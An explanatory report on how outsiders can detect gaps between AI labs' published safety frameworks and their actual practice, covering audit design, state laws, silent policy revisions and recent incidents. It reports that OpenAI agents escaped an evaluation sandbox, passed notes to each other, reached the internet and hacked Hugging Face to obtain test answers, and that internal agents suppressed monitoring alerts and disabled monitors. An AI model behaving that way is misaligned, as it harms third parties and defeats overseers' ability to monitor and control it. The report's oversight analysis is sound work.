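# Detecting hidden gaps between stated and actual safety practice at AI labs

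## What is a gap between stated and actual safety practice?

A safety framework is a policy that sets out how an AI company will test its models for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it must have in place before it uses or releases them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The frameworks mostly concern catastrophes: a model that helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon, carries out a large cyberattack, or escapes its developer's control.

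Most of the work that a lab's safety framework governs happens inside the company, where few outsiders can see it. If the lab skips a required test or runs it too late, its public documents could look much the same as if it had followed the framework. A deviation is an instance in which a lab does not do what its framework requires, and the people responsible may have reasons to hide it. An outsider's chance of finding a deviation depends on what kind it is, who is hiding it, and what the outsider is allowed to examine.

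### What a framework commits a lab to

A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them, and ties safeguards to the thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. High capability means that a system could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical capability means that it could open new ones. A system that reaches High "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before OpenAI deploys it. At Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

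Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) has chapters on Risk Reports, outside review of those reports, and governance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the policy's commitment that tests of capability and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) will be "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate".

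The OpenAI sentence implies a series of concrete acts, even though people can argue over what "sufficiently" and "as appropriate" oblige a lab to do. Staff must test the model, compare the result with the threshold and build the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, then reviews the safeguards and recommends anything from approval to further testing, and the company's leadership decides. Each act has a date, concerns a particular version of a model and should leave some trace.

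### How practice departs from policy

Suppose a lab has promised to test the final version of every model for knowledge of biological weapons before release, with ten attempts at each question, and to publish the result. The lab can break this promise in four ways. It can skip the test. It can run the test three weeks after release, when the result can no longer inform the decision to release. It can run a different test, say on an earlier version of the model or with one attempt per question. Or it can run the test as promised and then misreport the result, for instance by publishing that the model stayed below a threshold it had crossed.

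Each kind of gap leaves different evidence. A skipped test leaves no results, so an auditor has to know that it was due and that the lab's list of tests is complete. An auditor can identify a late test from its dates. If the lab ran a different test from the one it described, the summary can still look perfect, because the discrepancy is in technical settings that few readers would think to ask for. Detecting a false report requires comparing the published figure with the raw output. A lab can also combine these gaps, for example by skipping a test and then announcing that the model passed.

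Staff may deviate from a policy by mistake, believing that they followed it, for example when someone loads the wrong version of the model. They may also deviate through neglect, when they knew or should have known that a step was due and didn't do it, but made no attempt to hide this. Concealment is deliberate action to stop others from finding a deviation, by withholding, altering or inventing evidence. It is a separate act from the deviation and can come much later. An engineer who tested the wrong version in March, noticed in May and edited the log in June made an honest mistake and then concealed it. This matters to auditors because mistakes and neglect usually leave the records unaltered. A check that finds nine in ten of those deviations may find far fewer once somebody is choosing what the checker sees.

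Concealment also varies in how many people take part. If one team hides a skipped test, it hides it from the executives too. An auditor can still rely on the other teams and their records, and management has its own interest in learning the truth. If management takes part, it can choose which documents the auditor receives and which employees the auditor meets, and employees who object must object to their own boss. In the widest case, the whole leadership takes part and has outside help, perhaps from a contractor who backs the false account or an evaluator who knowingly signs a false report. The auditor can then rely on little except individual dissenters and records held by people outside the scheme.

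OpenAI's procedure shows roughly where these lines would fall. If evaluation staff sent the Safety Advisory Group a doctored result, both the group and OpenAI's leaders would be among those deceived. Leaders could reject the group's advice without breaking any rule, since they make the final decision. But if they then told the public that the group had approved the release, the group's members would know this was false, and the concealment would depend on their silence.

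### Who can see whether a lab follows its policy

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) traces the problem to the fact that the people who implement a framework know more about its implementation than nearly everyone else. Those who know less include senior managers, the board of directors, and employees whose work gives them limited visibility, as well as customers, governments and rival labs.

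Outsiders see the model and whatever the lab publishes. A user can find out that a model refuses a question about pathogens, but not whether anyone tested it before launch. Announcements are no easier to check. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on a model called Astra until it had stronger security controls in place. That may well be true, but readers of the announcement cannot confirm that the work stopped, or which work it was.

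A board sees mostly what management brings to it. Employees are closer to the evidence, but someone who works on chip efficiency or a consumer app has little reason to open the evaluation records, and may not have permission. Anthropic is fairly open with its own people. It shares the full version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for safety work, with all full-time employees, the board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The public gets a redacted version, partly because details of current protections would help attackers. But the roadmap describes the company's intentions and its own account of its progress, so even someone who reads the full version hasn't checked the work itself. Since April 2026 the trust has also had the power to request external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

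There are good reasons for this kind of secrecy, which is partly why gaps are hard to detect. Outsiders cannot tell whether a lab is withholding a document to protect its security or to hide a deviation from its stated practice.

### What a check can establish

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. A compliance review is an outside check of whether a lab follows its own framework. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework, and the way the lab carries it out, is good enough to control the risk. A lab that runs nineteen of the twenty demanding tests it promised is not compliant, but its models may well be safer than those of a compliant lab that promised and ran only one weak test.

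A lab can close a gap by doing more or by promising less. In its commentary on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, GovAI concluded that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments "that won't be followed in practice". That position is reasonable, but it means a fall in the number of deviations could reflect weaker promises with no change in conduct, so anyone who tracks compliance over time also has to track the wording of the commitments.

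Two numbers describe how good a check is. Detection probability is the chance that the check finds a deviation that exists. It is meaningful only for a specified level of access, effort and period, because two people reading documents for a week will have a different chance of finding a deviation than ten people with system access for a year. The false alarm rate is the chance that the check reports a deviation when there is none.

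Suppose that 20 of 100 labs have a deviation. A check finds 12 of those 20, so its detection probability is 60 per cent. It also wrongly flags 4 of the 80 compliant labs, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Sixteen labs therefore receive an adverse finding, and 12 of them have a deviation. The other 84 receive a clean report, but 8 of these have a deviation that the check missed. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a lab has a deviation from 20 per cent to about 10 per cent.

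Now let the 20 labs conceal their deviations well enough to push the detection probability down to 15 per cent. The check finds 3 of them. Of the 93 labs with clean reports, 17 have a deviation, or 18 per cent, which is hardly better than knowing nothing. In general, if p is the share of labs with a deviation, d the detection probability and f the false-alarm rate, then

chance of a deviation after a clean report = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

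When d is close to f, the report provides almost no information, however long it is. Homewood and colleagues list a false sense of security among the dangers of an inaccurate review, and the arithmetic supports this. Only a dozen or so companies have frameworks, which is too few to measure d for AI labs by counting, so any estimate has to rely on data from fields with more cases.

### What the law and formal pledges now require

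California law requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, with an effective date of 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can therefore break the law by deviating from its framework, and commit a further violation by lying about it. The state Attorney General enforces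 the Act through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

Most of what California learns under SB 53 comes from the developers. They publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They also assess the risks of using their models internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The Act gives employees a reporting channel but does not require an outside audit.

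Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo an annual independent audit of compliance under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which became law in early July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois as the third state to enact this kind of law, after California and New York, and the only one of the three to require such an audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties do not begin until 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only the Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

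The terms of an audit strongly affect what it can detect. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate engrossed, bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the lab and bars the lab from making payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted copies of what the lab has published, but the access clause does not mention interviews or live systems. The lab may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must judge whether the lab has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, so it can leave out minor ones. The lab then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

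In the European Union, the relevant document is the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, while those that don't must show this by other means. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act as adopted allowed the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, the Code requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A model evaluation would not establish whether the lab followed the rest of its framework.

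The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary as well. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (the White House now lists SpaceX in xAI's place). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found no mechanism for enforcing it. Each company agreed to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this work.

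The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, they are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will implement the controls, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for the controls and "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance with the accord. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

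Under the accord, as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), these auditors will assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". That scope is narrower than a lab's framework in one respect, because a lab whose monitors all work could pass the assessment even if it had released a model without a test that its own framework required.

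## How can a published safety policy be turned into checks?

A reviewer needs questions that evidence can settle to find out whether a lab followed its framework, but frameworks rarely contain them. For example, a commitment to seek internal and external feedback on a report doesn't specify whose feedback the lab must seek, by when, or whether anyone has to act on it. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to turn a policy into something a reviewer can assess: grade the text as it stands, translate it into specific controls, or translate it into processes and grade their maturity.

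### Grading the text, the controls or the process

The cheapest option is to grade the lab directly against the text of its policy. The reviewer marks each commitment as pass or fail, or as compliant, partly compliant or non-compliant. Readers can compare the results with the published policy, and nobody has to pay a firm to write a separate set of tests. But the reviewer decides what each commitment means while grading it. Homewood and colleagues warn that some commitments are so vague that a wide range of behaviour would satisfy them, which turns the review into box-ticking. For example, a lab could meet a commitment to seek external feedback by calling one friendly professor.

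A control is a policy, process or technical measure that modifies a risk. To build a control framework, the lab or a firm it hires writes down the outcome each commitment should secure, then lists controls that would secure it. Homewood and colleagues give a mock example in which the outcome is that a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) stays accurate after release. Their five controls are two named monitors, an escalation protocol for the engineer on call, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of threats and a check-in meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and records a yes or no for each.

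Those answers are much harder to dispute than a grade. But a lab could get five yeses with an out-of-date safety case, because the monitors missed something or nobody raised it at the meeting. The review also leaves out any commitment for which nobody wrote a control, so a lab that writes its own controls may be able to hide a gap without falsifying any records, by not writing a control for that commitment.

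Maturity grading rates how well a process usually runs, from 1 (reactive) to 5 (optimised). For a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities, a lab at level 1 makes few or no forecasts. At level 3, it has a fully described process that staff carry out consistently and managers use in their decisions. Level 3 is often the target, and a lab that reaches it counts as compliant. The grade can hide a single bad case. If a lab tested nineteen releases impeccably but skipped the twentieth because a rival was about to launch, its process might still deserve a 3.

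Homewood and colleagues suggest grading the plain text for a minimal review and using controls for more ambitious ones. None of their suggested packages relies on maturity grades. Controls seem best for finding hidden deviations, because they direct the reviewer to individual cases. The reviewer should still keep the original wording beside each control and list every commitment that has no control.

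### A commitment worked through

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a fairly precise commitment: "Prior to deployment, every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations." Scalable Evaluations are automated tests with preset scores that indicate when a model may have reached a dangerous threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. An auditor would have to break the commitment down roughly as follows.

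| Element | What the framework provides | What the auditor still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Every covered model goes through the suite, and the group receives a report | Which tests belonged to the suite on that date |
| Actor | The group receives the report; OpenAI names nobody who runs the tests | Which role answers for the tests and the report |
| Deadline | Before deployment | Whether deployment begins with the first customer or the first internal use |
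| Population | New or updated deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Who rules a deployment out, and on what record |
| Evidence | The report, and a record of the group's decision and reasoning | Raw results, model version, test settings, time of deployment |
| Deviation | No definition | A covered deployment with a test missing, late or run on another version, or with no report |

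Even this sentence leaves gaps. The words "prior to deployment" apply to the tests, but the sentence about the report has no deadline. The auditor can reasonably apply the same deadline to the report, since the group could hardly advise on a release that had already happened, but should record this as an interpretation. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI explains that its tests should approximate the most an attacker could get out of the model, with the highest-capability settings and a version that almost never refuses. A run on weaker settings would satisfy the sentence quoted above but still fall short of the policy.

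The hardest part is determining which models the policy covers. OpenAI includes updated or distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and a lab normally learns of such an increase by testing for it. If the lab never tests an update, it may never class that update as covered, and the records will show no missing test. Suppose a lab makes 40 deployments in a year and classes 9 as covered. An auditor who sees only those 9 can find late or careless tests, but not a model the lab wrongly excluded. The auditor needs to see all 40, with the reason for each exclusion.

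Under an exception in a footnote, models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below the High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures". It is unclear whether testing counts as a safety measure. A lab that thinks it does may have no test results for a fine-tuned model, but an auditor who reads the exception more narrowly will expect them.

Some commitments are too conditional to test. OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators if it decides a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". It could go years without an outside evaluation and without breaking this commitment. An auditor can only look for a record that someone considered whether to seek one, and report the commitment as untestable if there is no record. Homewood and colleagues propose that labs replace such optional clauses with conditions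 that trigger a definite step.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI explained in its safety report for the release, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Under the framework, a High rating in cybersecurity brings several requirements, including safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against a model evading human control, rather than a user misusing it.

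The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged within days that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place and had therefore broken California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Its defence concerned the wording. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had recently realised the text was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any model rated High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant that they were necessary only when High capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It promised to make this explicit in a later version.

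The disputed passage is a table with one column for risks and another for safeguards. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column, but the safeguards entry has no such condition, so on a plain reading the requirement covers every model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's reading has some support, since the only risk in that row that involves a model evading control arises together with long-range autonomy. But a separate table already requires a misalignment safeguards report for models with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. If the cybersecurity row also required both, it would add little. The plain reading seems better, though OpenAI's is not absurd. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, went further, writing on X that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

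OpenAI's reading also depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which OpenAI could not measure well. It acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this capability and relied on substitutes and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The system card also reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still producing new findings after tens of hours of analysis. The framework defines long-range autonomy differently, but this observation makes it less obvious that the model lacked it. OpenAI was monitoring internal use of the model after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

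The two sides largely agree about what OpenAI did but disagree about what it had promised. OpenAI published its interpretation on the day of the release, when it already knew which interpretation the release required, so an outsider cannot tell from this whether the company had always understood the sentence that way. Dated internal records might show it. A checklist from 2025 that made long-range autonomy a condition would support OpenAI's account, while records of staff spending the winter preparing misalignment safeguards for the first model to reach High would undermine it.

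In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher points out that no authority has to settle such a dispute before a model ships. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, so this is the accuser's account, but it describes similar arguments at other labs. Google had committed to new evaluations when an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which scored 84.6 per cent on a benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then later said it had done additional ones. xAI had set a limit of 50 per cent on how often a model could lie on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Google was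 disputing whether its update counted as a new case under the check, and xAI was disputing whether its model was an exception.

The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation of OpenAI. The argument was still unresolved in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, which seems to meet the condition OpenAI had relied on in February. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about whether those models had reached the Critical threshold, and said it was conducting a review. In August it was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls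 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Changes that the lab's own account leaves out

A new version of a policy can resolve an ambiguity, but it also changes the standard that an auditor applies. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how often labs tell readers about such changes. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks, along with each developer's own account of its revisions, such as a changelog or a blog post. Seven developers had published more than one labelled version, and Zhu traced 710 instances of commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Four of the pairs came from xAI, which published no account of its revisions, so the rates of unmentioned changes are based on the other eight pairs, from six developers.

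Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the scope of a commitment, its trigger, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the lab discloses or what follows from a result. Each material change was then announced, partially announced or silent. A partial announcement names the commitment or its general class without saying what changed or in which direction. Microsoft, for example, went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve, and its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence". With M material changes, of which P are partially announced and S silent,

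strict silent revision rate = (S + P) / M, and lenient silent revision rate = S / M.

Of 392 material changes, 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate, which includes both groups, was 64 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 59 to 69). The lenient rate, which includes only the silent changes, was 30 per cent (26 to 35). The strict rate ranged from 48 per cent for one Google DeepMind revision to 86 per cent for Microsoft's. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

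| Kind of change | Number | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 70% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| Newly added | 151 | 62% | 27% |
| All | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Under the strict standard, labs made weakenings silently more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs. Under the lenient standard, the difference is close to zero and not statistically significant in Zhu's test (p = 0.74). Labs therefore mention the two kinds of change about equally often, but are vaguer about weakenings. Across all twelve pairs, 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments were weakenings, removals or relocations. The share falls to about 48 per cent when the 173 new commitments are included.

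Some of the silent changes are large. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause or delay its models whenever it could not meet the safety procedures they required. In the corresponding passage of version 2.0, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account. OpenAI dropped a commitment to continue enabling external research and government access, leaving a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this. By contrast, Meta stated plainly that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Anthropic is the only developer to publish redlines, which mark every change to the text. It published them for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent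 under the strict standard.

The coding is the study's weak point. A Claude model first coded all 710 rows. Zhu then examined 244 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after spot-checking 45 and correcting one. Across three repeat runs, 249 rows had at least one disagreement with Zhu's codes. Zhu re-examined those rows and had fresh model instances code them again blind. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but their agreement on whether a change was announced was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Zhu was the only human coder, and every model came from Anthropic, whose policy is among those in the study.

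During the re-examination and review, the lenient rate dropped from 53 to 30 per cent, while the strict rate moved only from 67 to 64. The strict rate is therefore more stable, and the lenient one could change again if human coders repeated the work. Zhu also has no comparison with other industries, and does not treat silence as evidence of intent. The people who write changelogs may simply prefer to describe what they added.

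Zhu notes that an auditor who works only from the current text "inherits every silent change as the new baseline". Conduct that broke the policy in March may comply with the version the auditor downloads in October. The legal duties to publish and justify revisions do not fully solve this, because a lab can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed.

### What to fix before looking at the evidence

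The auditor should begin with a dated copy of the policy and judge each decision by the text in force on the day the lab made it. A version number is not enough to identify that text, because developers sometimes replace a file without giving it a new label. Zhu found nine such files. Most of the differences were trivial, but Meta's replacement of version 1.1 narrowed the scope of the whole framework and changed the trigger for withholding a model. An auditor can guard against unlabelled changes by storing the file with its hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if they do.

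The auditor must also decide which documents count. Besides its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, under which risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its main policy. A lab could fail under one document and pass under another, so the audit report has to name the document each finding is based on.

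Next, before opening any records, the auditor can send the lab a list of the policy's important terms, such as "deployment", "covered" and "material increase", and ask for its written interpretation of each. If someone had done this with OpenAI in 2025, the February dispute would have been a question of fact. If the lab and the auditor cannot agree, the auditor can test the lab's conduct against both interpretations and publish both results. A stricter interpretation will lead to more reported deviations and more false alarms, so the report should show which interpretation produced each finding. The list will show the lab what the auditor is looking for, but the auditor can still keep the choice of cases secret.

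Exceptions need the same treatment, because a lab that can invent them afterwards can excuse almost anything. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if it acknowledges this publicly, judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures in place of the required ones. An auditor can list every such clause in advance, along with who may invoke it and what record its use should leave. If the lab then claims an exception that is not on the list, or has no record of it from before the decision, the auditor should count the case as a deviation and include the lab's explanation.

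## Which gaps at AI labs have come to light, and how?

Most of the recent gaps at AI labs that outsiders know about are known because the lab found the problem and published it. The others came to light through a company that a lab's models had attacked, a state investigation, a watchdog group and an anonymous employee. No public evidence proves that any lab deliberately hid a deviation, although California has made allegations of that kind against OpenAI. In some cases it isn't clear that the lab broke a published commitment, because the failure was in a safeguard it believed it had. These cases are still relevant to detection, because an outsider would have needed the same evidence to find them.

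### OpenAI's monitors and the attack on Hugging Face

In March 2026, a member of OpenAI's staff announced in *How we monitor internal coding agents* that the company now monitored "99.9% of internal coding traffic" for signs of misalignment. The monitor, a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything that a coding agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) saw and did, including its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The more serious cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups, went unmonitored.

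In July, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in search of the test's answers. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had already been monitoring many of its training runs and "a significant majority of internal coding agent usage", but that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

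Both statements can be true because they concern different activities. The March figure is a share of internal coding traffic, which presumably means the work that employees give to coding agents. OpenAI's August account treats evaluations, the tests a lab runs on its models, separately. Suppose a lab runs a million agent sessions in a month, 900,000 for coding and 100,000 for evaluations. If it monitors 99.9 per cent of the coding sessions and none of the evaluations, it covers 89.9 per cent of all sessions, and its published figure is still correct. The sessions it leaves out may also be the most dangerous, since OpenAI runs its cybersecurity evaluations with some safeguards switched off.

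Still, a reader in March could easily have taken 99.9 per cent to cover nearly everything that OpenAI's agents did inside the company. One commenter asked why OpenAI did not monitor the last 0.1 per cent, but a more useful question would have been what total the percentage referred to. OpenAI's wording also changed, oddly, from "99.9%" in March to "a significant majority" by August. OpenAI may have been describing a longer period that began before March, or it may just have been using more cautious wording. An auditor could find out from the session counts behind each claim, broken down by type of use.

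OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because staff ran the test after the breach, when they had already used the investigation's findings to make the monitors better at catching this behaviour. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. An auditor can check that rule much more easily than the March figure, because it specifies which runs it covers.

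OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal system on 12 May and had reached the internet by 26 May. Around that time, an internal team observed both the notes and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using the shared system to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The shared system failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it knew about, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

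OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. OpenAI connected the alert to the attack on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July, about eight weeks after its staff had first noticed agents going online without permission.

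By OpenAI's own account, the leaders responsible for handling the July outage did not know about the message board or its significance, although responders had identified it a week earlier. An auditor who interviewed only those leaders on 6 July could have received an honest but wrong answer. OpenAI later wrote in a blog post that the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in a technical report published the same day, it wrote that they "could have" done so.

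The isolation of the test environment is also in dispute. OpenAI said in its first statement, on 21 July, that its benchmarks ran in "a highly isolated environment". In the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), a group of state officials alleged that OpenAI had "failed to confirm" that the environment was secure and isolated. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment, and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. Dated test records could show whether it did the testing. Even if it did, this is a weak defence of the decision to resume on 7 July, because agents had already got out in May by a different route.

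None of this shows that OpenAI kept the monitors off to avoid seeing something. The company says it had not extended all its safeguards to internal evaluations, which sounds more like neglect than concealment. The six-day outside investigation that Charnock and colleagues describe concerned the agents' behaviour, so it does not settle what the staff intended.

### California's allegations against OpenAI

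California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026. The claims in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are allegations, which the state makes "based on information and belief". The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53, the state's law on safety frameworks. Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation and the surrender of any profits from them.

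Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but the complaint's opening paragraphs do not identify those policies. He also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it conducted its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. If OpenAI did say this, the assurance would be much harder to reconcile with unmonitored evaluations than the 99.9 per cent figure is. A court or an auditor would need the original statement and its date, because the complaint's introduction only paraphrases it.

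The two sides also describe the discovery differently. In the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its own alert started the investigation, and OpenAI then notified Hugging Face. The accounts might be compatible if OpenAI first heard of the attack from Hugging Face's disclosure and found its own role three or four days later. Either way, the responders who traced the June alert to an evaluation already knew that something had gone wrong.

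In the allegation most relevant to concealment, Bonta claims that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The complaint contrasts this with the 27 such incidents that the company had disclosed publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most a third of the incidents it knew of.

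The difference could have innocent explanations. OpenAI's public page is titled *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, and a count of incidents that affected outsiders would naturally be smaller than one that included agents caught inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI may also have found more incidents after it published the lower number, or counted a group of related events as one. But it may have known about serious incidents and chosen not to publish them. An investigator couldn't tell which explanation is right from the totals alone. They would need the full list of incidents, the date of each, the date staff first knew about it, and the definition OpenAI used for each count.

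California alleges in its complaint that it could not get such a list because OpenAI refused to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI has so far answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The state says it knows roughly how many incidents there were but, despite its legal powers, hasn't been able to examine them all. The refusal alone would not show that the missing records contain anything worse.

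OpenAI disputes Bonta's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He described an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, with detailed technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. The statements Boone quotes do not address the difference between 80 and 27.

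The complaint also draws on a disclosure that OpenAI made in early October. As Boone summarises the passage, OpenAI had discovered that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This creates another problem for coverage figures, because a lab could count a session as monitored if the monitor was running at the start, even if the agent later turned it off. An auditor would have to check that monitors stayed on and that their alerts reached someone.

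### Reasoning that Anthropic exposed to its reward function

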